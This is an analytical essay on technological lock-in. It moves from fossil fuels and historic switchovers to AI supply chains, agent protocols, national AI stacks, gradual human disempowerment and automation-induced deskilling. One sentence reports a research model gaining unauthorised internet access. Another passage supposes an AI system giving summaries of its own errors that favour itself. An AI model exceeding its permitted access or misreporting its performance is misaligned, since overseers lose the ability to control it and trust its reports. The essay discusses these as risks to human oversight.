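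Hughes thought that only something as large as a war would disrupt a mature system's momentum. Sovacool, Lovell and Ting (2018), in *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, cite research showing that regulation and social movements can also alter it, especially when technology is changing too. They add that mature systems can be reorganised, lose public support or decline, as electric streetcars did in the United States. Momentum is also hard to measure before somebody tries to change the system, which is the concept's weakness. Inferring strong momentum only from a system's survival does not explain why it survived.

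Belief in technological determinism can have effects even if determinism is false. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a similar remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen. If a minister believes that a technology will arrive on its suppliers' terms whatever the government does, the minister has little reason to bargain over those terms.

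### How fossil fuels became locked in

The best-studied case is "carbon lock-in", the persistence of energy systems that run on fossil fuels. In *Understanding carbon lock-in*, Unruh (2000) argues that technologies and institutions developed together and now sustain each other. He calls the combination a "techno-institutional complex".

Cars show how an embedded technology becomes hard to govern. In 1885 the petrol engine seemed less promising than steam or electricity, because it was noisy, complicated and dangerous. But petrol was a very cheap by-product of making kerosene, and a few chance events also helped. Mass production then made petrol cars cheaper and better. Drivers needed roads and filling stations, and once these existed, cars became more useful. Governments built many of the roads, and since 1956 the United States has paid for highways largely with taxes on fuel, so more driving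 has brought in more money for roads. Carmakers, oil companies, road builders and drivers who had bought houses far from their jobs all had reasons to lobby for this to continue.

Unruh also reports evidence that fossil fuel use persists even where cutting it would save money. In 1980 the UK Department of Energy identified cost-effective ways to cut the country's energy intensity by 20%. After people had adopted these, a 1990 study found ways to cut it by another 20%. Many economists reply that such measures must have hidden costs, or firms would already have adopted them. Unruh concedes that systematic research had not settled this question, which is much like the dispute over QWERTY. But his argument doesn't depend entirely on the savings being real, because fossil fuels also do damage that their users don't pay for.

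Seto, Davis and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Lock-In*, divide lock-in into three types. Physical lock-in comes from long-lived equipment such as power stations, pipelines and buildings. Institutional lock-in comes from laws, subsidies and the organisations that benefit from them. Behavioural lock-in comes from habits and social norms, such as driving to work. They warn that attacking one type can increase resistance from the others. In 2018, for example, the French government planned to raise fuel taxes. This change in the law met resistance partly because many people in small towns and rural areas had no practical way to get around without a car. Large protests followed, and the government cancelled the increase.

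Physical lock-in can persist even when the alternative is cheaper to build. Suppose electricity from a new wind farm costs $50 per megawatt-hour, including construction, and electricity from a new coal plant costs $70, so nobody would build the coal plant. The owner of an existing coal plant, however, compares the wind farm's $50 with only the cost of fuel and upkeep, perhaps $30. Coal emits about a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so the owner would keep the plant running until a carbon tax exceeded $20 a tonne. Seto and colleagues cite estimates that replacing existing coal plants early could take a tax of up to $100 a tonne, and that replacing petrol cars could take more than $1,000, which would add over $2 to the price of a litre of petrol. These estimates predate large falls in the cost of solar panels and batteries, so the taxes needed are probably lower now.

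Researchers measure physical lock-in by adding up "committed emissions", the carbon dioxide that existing equipment would release if it ran for its expected lifetime. Seto and colleagues cite a 2010 estimate of 496 billion tonnes, nearly half of it from power plants. In 2022 the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put the figure at 660 billion tonnes from 2018 onwards, with a range of 460 to 890 billion. Planned power plants would raise it to 850 billion. For comparison, pathways that limit warming to 1.5°C allow about 510 billion tonnes in total before the world reaches net zero.

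The word "committed" is too strong, because owners and governments decide how long a plant runs. In one study covered by Seto and colleagues, the world's existing power plants would emit 307 billion tonnes if each ran for 40 years, but only 98 billion if each ran for 20. Britain got about two-fifths of its electricity from coal in 2012 and closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024. Lock-in made this change more expensive, because closing a plant early wastes money its owners have already spent, but did not prevent it. Unruh describes carbon lock-in as persistent but not permanent.

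In a later article, Unruh suggests that escaping lock-in may require forces from outside the system. The Stockholm Environment Institute's *Breaking the habit of fossil fueled development* gives the 1973 oil embargo as an example of a shock that governments and campaigners can use to promote change. However, some well-established systems have changed without a disaster.

### Three escapes

| Change | Cost | Time taken | Who coordinated it |
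|---|---|---|---|
| Southern US railways adopt a common gauge, 1886 | Each company paid for its own track and trains; a reliable total is hard to find | Under four months from agreement to conversion, then about 36 hours of track work | The railway companies |
| Sweden starts driving on the right, 1967 | About 630 million kronor, or $120 million at the time | Four years of preparation, then ten minutes for the change itself | A state commission |
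| Countries phase out CFCs under the Montreal Protocol, 1987 | About $235 billion worldwide by 2060 for the protocol as a whole, in a 1997 estimate for the Canadian government | Until 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in developing ones | Governments, through a treaty |

Most southern railways in the United States had tracks 5 feet apart, while northern ones used 4 feet 8½ or 4 feet 9 inches. At the boundary, workers had to unload the wagons or change their wheels. The Illinois Central and the Mobile and Ohio had already converted, which put pressure on their competitors. But a railway surrounded by other southern lines would have cut itself off by converting alone. Managers therefore met in Atlanta in February 1886 and agreed to convert together, starting on 31 May. Many of their companies already belonged to a cartel, so they were used to making joint decisions.

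The work was also fairly easy. Crews had to move only one rail, by three inches, and could drive many of the new spikes beforehand. The railways chose 4 feet 9 inches, which was close enough to the northern standard for trains to run on both, and left the last half-inch adjustment for routine maintenance.

Sweden's change met much more opposition. In a 1955 referendum, 83% voted to keep driving on the left, but in 1963 parliament decided to switch. Neighbouring countries drove on the right, and most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left, which suited driving on the right. The commission organised new road signs and junctions and ran a huge publicity campaign. Early on 3 September 1967, with most private traffic banned, the remaining drivers stopped at 4:50, moved to the other side and set off again at 5:00. Arthur's imaginary drivers stayed on one side because everyone else did,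 and in Sweden the same incentive made the new rule easy to enforce once everyone had moved. Buses and trams were a bigger problem because their doors were on the wrong side, and several cities gave up most or all of their trams.

CFCs could be replaced gradually, since a refrigerator with a new coolant works fine next to one with an old coolant. The Montreal Protocol started with a plan to halve the use of the main CFCs, and governments tightened it as evidence accumulated and companies developed substitutes. Limits on trade with countries outside the treaty made it costly to stay out, while a fund created in 1990 helped developing countries pay for the change. Some of the substitutes, called HFCs, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those as well. The treaty comes close to what Collingridge recommended, because governments acted before the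 science was complete and gave themselves a way to correct the decision.

In all three cases, people could describe precisely what had to change, had a workable alternative or were close to one, and could expect others to switch too. They also kept most of the existing system. Swedish drivers kept their cars and most of their roads, and people still used refrigerators.

These are successes, so they don't show how often such attempts fail. The United States passed a law in 1975 to encourage metric measurement, but made the change voluntary and set no deadline, and Americans still buy petrol by the gallon. The contrast suggests that a good alternative is not enough unless someone can assure people that everyone else will switch.

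### When the technology acts and advises

AI could make such changes easier. Much of the work in Sweden was planning and telling people what to do, and AI systems can already help with both. A firm replacing its software might use AI to rewrite old programs and move records, and a rival supplier trying to win the firm's business would have good reason to offer this help.

Unlike a railway track, an AI system may supply the information officials use to decide whether to keep it. An official deciding whether a benefits office could manage without its AI system may depend on that system for a summary of the claims it has handled and the mistakes it has made. The summary could be wrong in the system's favour without any intention to deceive, for example because the system does not detect its own errors. Collingridge worried that experts tied to a technology would be too optimistic about it, and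 he relied on experts who disagreed with them to expose mistakes. That check would be weaker if the supplier, the official and the critics all relied on the same AI model.

The change would also be harder to specify. An inspector can measure a railway's gauge with a rod, and the Montreal Protocol lists chemicals by name. No check that simple can show whether a new AI model matches the old one, and even long tests may miss the rare cases that matter most.

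Unlike old railway track, an AI agent may also be in the middle of a task when its owner decides to replace it. It might hold passwords, have payments pending and be exchanging messages with other companies' agents. A research model at OpenAI gained unauthorised internet access in September 2026, which shows that an AI system can exceed its operators' intended limits but is not evidence that it would resist being replaced. The owner would still have to cancel the agent's access and find out what it had left unfinished.

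## Which infrastructure choices could entrench AI's course?

An owner might replace an AI agent within weeks, but the data centre where it runs may stand for twenty years and the power plant that supplies it for thirty. Durable equipment does not always entrench AI's course, since a power line can serve any customer connected to it. A message format, however, can outlast every machine that uses it. Entrenchment also depends on how many companies could supply a replacement and how much else would have to change at the same time.

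### Power plants and grids

Companies that want new gas-fired power for data centres have to wait for turbines. By August 2026 GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 gigawatts of gas turbines, with deliveries scheduled for 2031, according to Jaffe's *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (2026). Siemens Energy had another 69 gigawatts on order and Mitsubishi 35. These three companies control more than 70% of production, according to Energy Central's *AI-Driven Demand for Gas Turbines Risks a New Energy Crunch*, which cites Bloomberg. S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026) reports that demand has tripled since before the pandemic, but that manufacturers' expansion plans would raise annual output by only about 30% by 2030.

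New gas plants may lock in a fuel for decades, but they do little to determine AI's course. A turbine that arrives in 2031 and runs for thirty years will burn gas until 2061. Energy Central puts the cost of a new combined-cycle plant at nearly $2,800 per kilowatt, so the owner of a one-gigawatt plant has to recover almost $2.8 billion. But chips run equally well on wind or nuclear power, and if demand from AI collapsed, the plant could supply homes and factories.

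Electricity grids influence where AI develops. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) points out that companies can install computers much faster than anyone can build substations or obtain permits, so money alone does not determine where data centres go. A region that builds grid connections first has an advantage in attracting later data centres.

### Chip manufacture

Most companies that design AI chips pay another company, called a foundry, to manufacture them. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC had 72.5% of the foundry market by revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). South Korea's Samsung came second with 5.9%, just ahead of China's SMIC with 5.4%. Counterpoint Research, which counts the market slightly differently, reports that TSMC's share rose from 69% in late 2024 to 73% in early 2026.

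These figures cover every kind of chip, including cheap ones for televisions. TSMC's position in advanced AI chips is probably stronger. TrendForce reports that demand for these chips had filled two of TSMC's most advanced groups of production lines. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, expects TSMC to have only 44% of the market in 2026, but he defines the market more broadly and includes companies that make chips of their own design.

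TSMC's competitors Intel and Samsung both had chips from their newest "2-nanometre" processes on the market in early 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But making millions of chips cheaply is harder than being first to sell one, and Counterpoint Research notes that Samsung was still trying to raise its yield, the share of chips that work.

To move a chip to another foundry, engineers have to redo much of the physical design and test it again, because each manufacturing process has its own rules for laying out a circuit. This can take a year or more, and the new foundry also needs spare capacity. The designer would still depend on ASML, the Dutch company from which all foundries capable of the most advanced work buy their extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. These machines print the finest patterns on silicon.

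### Chips and the software written for them

Chip design is less concentrated than chip manufacturing. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Nvidia's chips supply over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google's and Amazon's supply much of the rest.

Nvidia's customers have used its CUDA software since 2007, and many programs call it directly. Moving to another company's chips means rewriting those parts and tuning them until they run fast enough. Common programming tools handle some of the differences, so a firm that only runs a popular model has far less to do than one that trains its own. Google trains its leading models on chips it designed, which shows that a large company can manage without Nvidia, but this took Google about a decade of work on both chips and software.

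Nvidia's existing chips protect it less from competitors than a railway's track does, because total AI compute grows so quickly. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that continues, today's chips will provide only 30% of the total in a year and 9% in two years, even if they all stay in use. If Nvidia started with 60% of total compute but supplied only 40% of the compute added over the next year, its share would fall to about 46%. This would affect TSMC little, because it also makes the main competing chips.

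Estimates of how long AI chips stay useful differ. Kshirsagar and Chen think the chips lose their usefulness much sooner than companies' accounts assume. In 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI was developing so fast, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. Hudson Labs also records that Meta extended its estimate for most servers to five and a half years that same year.

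The dispute is partly about what "useful" means. In an analysis covered by Fortune (2026), a chip is obsolete once its revenue no longer covers running costs, the cost of capital and a share of the purchase price. SiliconANGLE rejects a life of two or three years because companies can move old training chips to inference, which is running finished models for customers. Both can be right. Suppose a chip costs $25,000, so its owner needs $5,000 a year to recover the price over five years, plus $1,500 a year for electricity and upkeep. If better chips push its revenue down to $3,000 a year, buying it was a mistake, but the owner will keep it running, as owners of old coal plants do, because the revenue still exceeds the running costs.

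### Data centres and cloud contracts

Companies write off data centre buildings over about twenty years, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *AI’s Reported Profits Rest on an Accounting Guess* (2026), while Fortune gives 40 to 45 years for steel mills and railway track. A data centre building can serve several generations of chips, but only if it can power and cool the new ones. Cruzes notes that air cooling alone stops being practical above roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts per rack, which is now a common load for AI. An old data centre may need new plumbing before it can hold new chips.

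Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of the compute they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Google and Amazon as Anthropic's.

According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI reportedly rents computing power mostly on long-term contracts. These contracts bind both sides, since a cloud company that has built capacity for one very large customer would struggle to fill it if that customer left. But the terms can change before a contract ends. OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated theirs in April 2026, and OpenAI gave up its share of revenue from the OpenAI products that Microsoft hosts.

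Some AI work is harder to move between sites than other work. Cruzes rates training as the least portable, because thousands of chips have to exchange results continuously and even small delays between them slow the whole run. Inference is easier to move, though it works best near its users. Less urgent jobs, such as a bank's overnight analysis of last month's transactions, can run almost anywhere. A developer can still start its next training run at another site, so the main obstacle to moving training is the shortage of suitable sites.

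### Models

The leading AI model changes much faster. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 changes of leader up to June 2026. Models since GPT-4 have led for a median of about seven weeks, according to Epoch AI, and none has led for as long as 100 days.

Counting models overstates how often the leading company changes. OpenAI's GPT-5 replaced the company's own o3-pro at the top in August 2025, and its GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5 in October. Some leads are also tiny. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, a gap far smaller than the margin of error. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, and says some stays at the top would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically clear increases. A separate Epoch AI comparison found that every model to reach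 the top since 2023 came from the United States, with Chinese models an average of seven months behind.

Open-weight models give customers another way to leave a closed-model provider. Since January 2026 the best open models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI. The gap varies by task, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months in a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that two recent open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow quickly.

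If a closed model disappeared tomorrow, a customer with enough compute could, after some retesting, switch to an open-weight model roughly as good as the best closed models of several months earlier. This option depends on developers continuing to publish their models' weights. They can stop doing so for future models, but they can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

### Agent protocols

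A protocol is a set of rules that lets programs from different makers exchange messages. The two best known for AI agents are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), from April 2025. MCP connects an AI application to tools and data. For example, a calendar company can run an MCP server that lists its software's functions, such as "find a free hour", which an agent can then call. A2A lets agents pass tasks to one another. Each agent publishes a "card" that gives its name, skills, address and how others can log in.

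Google and Anthropic no longer control their protocols alone. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, in June 2025, and a steering committee with members from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and other large companies took over technical decisions. In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block under the Linux Foundation. The new foundation's board handles money and admits projects, while MCP's maintainers decide what goes into the protocol. Anyone may propose a change to either protocol, or copy it and publish a different version, but a company's own version is of little use if other companies' agents don't support it.

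A shared protocol makes AI models easier to replace. A firm could switch from Claude to an open-weight model and keep the same MCP connections to its calendar and accounts, without the companies it deals with noticing. But the protocol also fixes what agents can tell one another and what they have to prove, and both sides of a transaction must support any change to it. Suppose a protocol lets an agent prove which company runs it, but not which person approved a payment. A bank can't demand that second proof until the company on the other side can supply it, and if 1,000 companies' agents all deal with one another, there are 499,500 pairs of companies.

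Updates can happen gradually, unlike Sweden's switch to driving on the right, which happened all at once. When an MCP connection opens, the two programs agree on which version to use, so old and new versions can coexist. Change can still be slow. Engineers published a replacement for the internet's main addressing system in 1998 because the old one was running out of addresses. More than 25 years later, only about half of Google's users reach it through the new system. MCP and A2A are still young enough to change fairly easily. The most important part to get right early is probably how agents identify themselves and whoever authorised them.

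### The layers compared

| Layer | Life of the asset | Serious suppliers | Cost of switching | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plants and grids | Thirty years or more | Three main makers of gas turbines, but many other sources of power | High once a plant exists; low between sources of electricity | GE Vernova's deliveries stretch to 2031 (Jaffe) |
| Chip manufacture | Decades for a factory; a few years at the leading edge | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel as challengers and SMIC in China | A year or more of redesign, plus a wait for capacity | TSMC has 72.5% of foundry revenue (TrendForce) |
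| Chips and their software | One to six years, depending on the definition | Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD; Huawei in China | Rewriting and tuning software; much less for simple uses | Nvidia has over 60% of compute (Epoch AI) |
| Data centres and cloud contracts | About twenty years for the building; several years for a long contract | Five large US owners, plus smaller cloud companies | High during a contract or a training run; lower for inference | The five own 71% of compute (Epoch AI) |
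| Models | About seven weeks in the lead, though a model stays in use for longer | Several US companies and several Chinese ones | Minutes for a person; retesting for a firm | 17 changes of leader in 28 months (Epoch AI) |
| Agent protocols | No fixed life | MCP and A2A, which do different jobs | Low for two partners; high for a whole network | Both are under the Linux Foundation |

### Can rival models rest on one chipmaker?

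OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete fiercely, but their models run almost entirely on chips made by TSMC. Airlines likewise compete for passengers while buying nearly all their large jets from Boeing or Airbus.

Competition among model developers can strengthen the companies that sell them compute. Suppose customers would pay up to $10 for a task, and providing the compute costs $2. If one company owned the only good model and many companies sold compute, the model's owner could keep most of the $8 difference. If ten companies had equally good models but only one sold compute, the compute seller could charge close to $10, because the developers could not buy it elsewhere. Customers may pay the same in both cases, so they cannot tell from a high price whether the model developer or the compute seller has the power.

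Infrastructure companies have power beyond setting prices. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, Herrera (2026) borrows the political economist Susan Strange's idea of "structural power", the ability to set the conditions under which others act without having to win each dispute. When a foundry has no spare capacity, its choice of whom to supply can decide which chip companies grow, and a cloud company has similar influence over new model developers.

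Google has power at several layers. It designs chips, owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute and develops leading models. It also rents compute to Anthropic, a rival, so it still earns rent if Anthropic's models win customers from its own. In a compute shortage, Google would have to choose between supplying its own researchers and supplying Anthropic's. Anthropic has some protection because Amazon is also a large supplier.

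However, a company or country with most of the hardware evidently cannot keep others from building good models. Chinese models have been only months behind the leaders, even though Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Their real disadvantage is smaller than that figure suggests, because it leaves out smuggled chips and compute that Chinese firms rent abroad.

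TSMC's power is also limited. It raised its prices by more than 5%, according to Zeng, which is modest for a company whose best production lines are full. Very high prices would encourage Nvidia and others to help Samsung or Intel catch up. TSMC also depends on ASML's machines and on US technology, and the US government uses that dependence to restrict which Chinese customers TSMC may serve. A few companies and the governments that can give them orders therefore share power at this layer.

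### Export controls and full-stack exports

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most capable AI chips and of equipment for making them. China's share of the world's compute has fallen, which suggests the controls have slowed its accumulation. However, Epoch AI cites an estimate, with significant uncertainty, that smugglers shipped more than 100,000 restricted Nvidia chips to China in 2024.

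The controls have also given Chinese suppliers a protected market. After the United States tightened its rules on Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for China, official exports paused. Huawei became China's leading source of AI compute, at least by rated speed, though real performance may be lower. Every Chinese developer who writes software for Huawei's chips makes them more useful to the next buyer, which is how increasing returns begin in Arthur's model. In April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to sell the more advanced H200 in China. Sales might win back some buyers, but companies that have already rewritten their software for Huawei have less reason to return, and all of them have seen that Washington can stop the supply.

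The United States is also trying to get other countries to depend on its technology. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to support exports of "full-stack" packages, in which groups of companies sell chips, cloud services, models, security and applications together. A country with few engineers gets a working system sooner this way than by assembling the parts itself. But the parts may be harder to replace separately, for instance if the applications work only with the supplier's cloud.

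These two policies conflict, because export controls work by cutting countries off, and a buyer of the full stack has to trust that the United States will not do that to it. The June 2026 order that barred all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 applied to allies too, and governments considering an American package are likely to remember it.

### National stacks

China comes closest to a full stack of its own, with Huawei's chips, SMIC's factories, domestic clouds and strong open-weight models. Its weak point is manufacturing. SMIC's revenue grew by 20% in the second quarter of 2026, to just over $3 billion, but TSMC's was about $40 billion. TrendForce attributes SMIC's growth to consumer electronics and supporting chips for AI, and does not mention AI processors. Because ASML is not allowed to sell its most advanced machines to China, SMIC has to use slower and more expensive methods to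 make chips with the finest features.

European and Indian plans are narrower. In 2025 the European Commission proposed up to five "AI gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each, supported by a €20 billion fund. India's government approved a mission of about $1.2 billion in 2024 and has since offered researchers and start-ups subsidised access to more than 38,000 chips. It also supports Indian AI models and a chip factory, which will make older kinds of chip. Both programmes rely mainly on chips designed in America and made in Taiwan.

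Such a data centre still brings some independence. Cruzes distinguishes legal sovereignty, such as owning data and having jurisdiction over it, from operational sovereignty, the ability to see what a system is doing and keep it running. A European operator with its own building and staff could continue through a dispute with an American cloud company. It could not get new chips if the United States stopped exports, but the chips it already had would keep working. That could give it several years, far more than a customer of a closed model gets.

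A country that stops relying on foreign AI suppliers can become dependent on a domestic one. Suppose a country's ministries buy AI from three foreign companies, and the government then requires a domestic supplier. If only one company qualifies, the ministries can no longer threaten to switch suppliers. The company's workers and investors will lobby to keep the rule, and ministers who funded the project will not want to call it a failure. Officials can also present any proposal to buy abroad as a threat to national security, even when the foreign product is better and the risk is small.

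A successful national system can give people reasons to put off a better one. France's state telephone service introduced Minitel, a national network of small terminals, in 1982 and gave millions of the terminals away. People used them to look up telephone numbers, book trains and shop, more than a decade before most households elsewhere could do so online. But Minitel was incompatible with the internet, and in 1997 Prime Minister Lionel Jospin warned that it risked holding back newer technology. The lock-in was temporary, as France did move to the internet and closed Minitel in 2012.

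Bratton's rival "Hemispherical Stacks" could therefore increase variety worldwide while reducing it within each country. If four blocs had one supplier each, the world would have four stacks, but a hospital in any bloc would have no other supplier to switch to. Several competing domestic suppliers, or rules that let customers move their data to another supplier, would make this less likely.

### Data centres in orbit

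Some companies want to avoid the shortage of power and land by putting data centres in space, where solar panels in the right orbit get sunlight almost all the time. Tests so far have been small. In November 2025 the US start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with one Nvidia H100 chip, which ran a small Google model and trained an even smaller one. The world's total AI compute equals about 20 million such chips, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

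Google plans to launch two prototype satellites with the company Planet by early 2027. It fired protons at one of its AI chips to simulate radiation in space, and the memory began to malfunction only at nearly three times the dose Google expects over five years. Google estimates that orbital data centres could compete on cost if launch prices fell to about $200 per kilogram, which it thinks might happen by the mid-2030s. Current prices are several times higher.

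SpaceX asked US regulators in January 2026 for permission to operate up to a million data-centre satellites. The application sets a maximum and does not commit SpaceX to build them, so it is weak evidence of how much computing will take place in orbit.

Cooling is a serious obstacle at large scale, because a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it away. A flat panel at 27°C sheds roughly 800 watts per square metre from its two sides combined, so a one-megawatt data centre would need at least 1,200 square metres of panel, before allowing for heat from the Sun and the Earth. Operators also cannot easily replace the chips on a satellite, so they would have to launch new satellites every few years. SpaceX already carries most of the mass sent to orbit, so a company that moved its computing into space to escape the queue for turbines could end up depending on a single launch provider.

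## Could institutions lose the ability to take decisions back from AI?

A government could own its chips, data centres and AI models and still be unable to run its tax office without them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of whole societies in this way. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence as AI replaces human labour and judgement step by step. It can happen without any person or AI planning it, if officials and managers keep making choices that look sensible at the time.

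The argument has six premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well. This is partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without people's labour, taxes, military service and consent.
2. AI will become able to do more and more of what these systems need people for.
3. Competition rewards firms and governments that delegate to AI and pushes aside those that hold back.
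4. As a system needs people less, they lose influence over it, and it serves them less well.
5. Losses of influence in the economy, culture and the state make one another worse.
6. These losses can go so far that people are no longer able to reverse them.

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humanity could permanently lose its influence even if AI improved slowly and every system did what its users asked. In the milder version of this outcome, people stay comfortable but no longer decide where the economy and the state are heading. In the extreme version, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

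### Does being needed protect people?

Most of today's economy consists of people working for other people. Kulveit and colleagues note that pay for labour has made up about 60% of US output for over a century, and that consumer spending is around 70% of output. States also depend on people's cooperation. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused an order to storm the Russian parliament that machines built to obey would have carried out, and the coup collapsed within days.

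The closest existing test of the first premise is the "rentier state", which gets most of its income from oil or similar sources instead of from taxing its citizens. Such governments can more easily ignore what their citizens want, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of a state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies. Norway is a partial counterexample. It has earned huge sums from oil since the 1970s and is still one of the world's most democratic countries, although it was already a democracy when it found the oil and still taxes its citizens heavily.

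Pensioners are a harder case for the argument. They do little paid work and no military service, yet rich countries spend more on pensions than on most other things. Their votes seem to protect them well enough. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that today's workers defend pensions because they expect to draw one, and that nobody has ever seen a state in which almost no citizens were needed. That is true, but it also means nobody knows how much protection would disappear if states no longer needed people's labour.

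### A tax office hands over its work

Suppose a tax office employs 1,000 officers, each of whom took three years to train. It begins using AI to assess ordinary returns. Refunds arrive in days instead of months, and the office keeps 200 officers to hear appeals. They still work through cases by hand, so they notice when the AI misreads a farmer's losses. If a minister wanted to undo the change, and each officer could train four recruits at a time, the office would have 1,000 officers again in three years.

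Appeals then pile up, partly because taxpayers use AI to write them, so the office automates appeals as well. It keeps ten officers to sign off the decisions. Undoing the change would now take nine years, because training could increase the ten officers to 50 in three years, 250 in six and 1,250 in nine. Reversal becomes difficult at this step because the office has lost most of the people who could do the work or teach it, even though the AI is no harder to switch off than before. Retired officers could shorten the wait if they still remembered the job.

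Finally, the office has AI draft the tax rules. Since a machine will apply them, the rules can include thousands of special rates that change every month. The new system might even be fairer, but no officer, however well trained, could work out a bill by hand. Parliament would have to pass a simpler tax law before people could take over again. It still has the legal power to return the work to people, but it has lost the practical means through a series of decisions that each made the service faster.

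### What have governments and firms delegated?

Governments are using more AI, and some have begun to draft rules with it. The US Government Accountability Office found that 11 federal agencies reported 1,110 uses of AI in 2024, nearly twice as many as in 2023. Their uses of generative AI, which produces text or images, rose from 32 to 282. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates set up an office to write and revise laws with AI, and said this could make lawmaking up to 70% faster. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini.

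These counts reveal little about who is in control, because a program that summarises letters and one that chooses whom to audit each count as one use. Officials who rewrite an AI's draft and lawmakers who debate it are still making the decision. The number of agencies that could still do the work without AI would be more useful, but nobody appears to collect it.

The third premise, about competition, fits firms and armies better than tax offices, which don't lose taxpayers to faster rivals. Kulveit and colleagues suggest other reasons for governments to delegate, such as lower costs and the appeal to rulers of staff who take no bribes and never refuse an order. Even among firms, few seem to need AI to survive so far, since most executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no effect on productivity.

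Expectations about AI, like competition, could leave institutions with fewer people able to do the work themselves. If students think AI will soon do the accounts, fewer of them will study accounting, and firms will have less reason to pay for training. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". It could leave a country short of accountants even if the AI turned out worse than expected.

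### Would the people in charge notice mistakes?

The ten officers who sign off appeals are a safeguard only if they sometimes refuse to sign. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it, makes refusal less likely. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating supposedly from an AI. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right 46% of the time and inexperienced ones 20%.

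Evidence from government is more reassuring. In three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that people were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. The civil servants may have been unusually wary, because the Dutch tax authority, relying partly on a risk-scoring algorithm, had recently wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Treating an AI system like a human expert can also be risky, because one system may advise on every case in the country.

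### Do people lose skills when AI helps them?

The radiologists' results suggest that experience helps people resist bad advice, so losing skills would also weaken oversight. The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The AI was on for some days and off for others.

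Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the change, while doctors were getting used to the system. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had already learned to work without AI.

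The study was observational, so something other than AI may have changed between the two periods. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the number of adenomas, and more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after AI was introduced. But the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of the patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel or make clear whether the later patients who went without AI were chosen at random. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone caused the drop.

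The harm to patients is uncertain too. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas as before, and the fall in the average number of adenomas per patient could have been due to chance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of skill loss.

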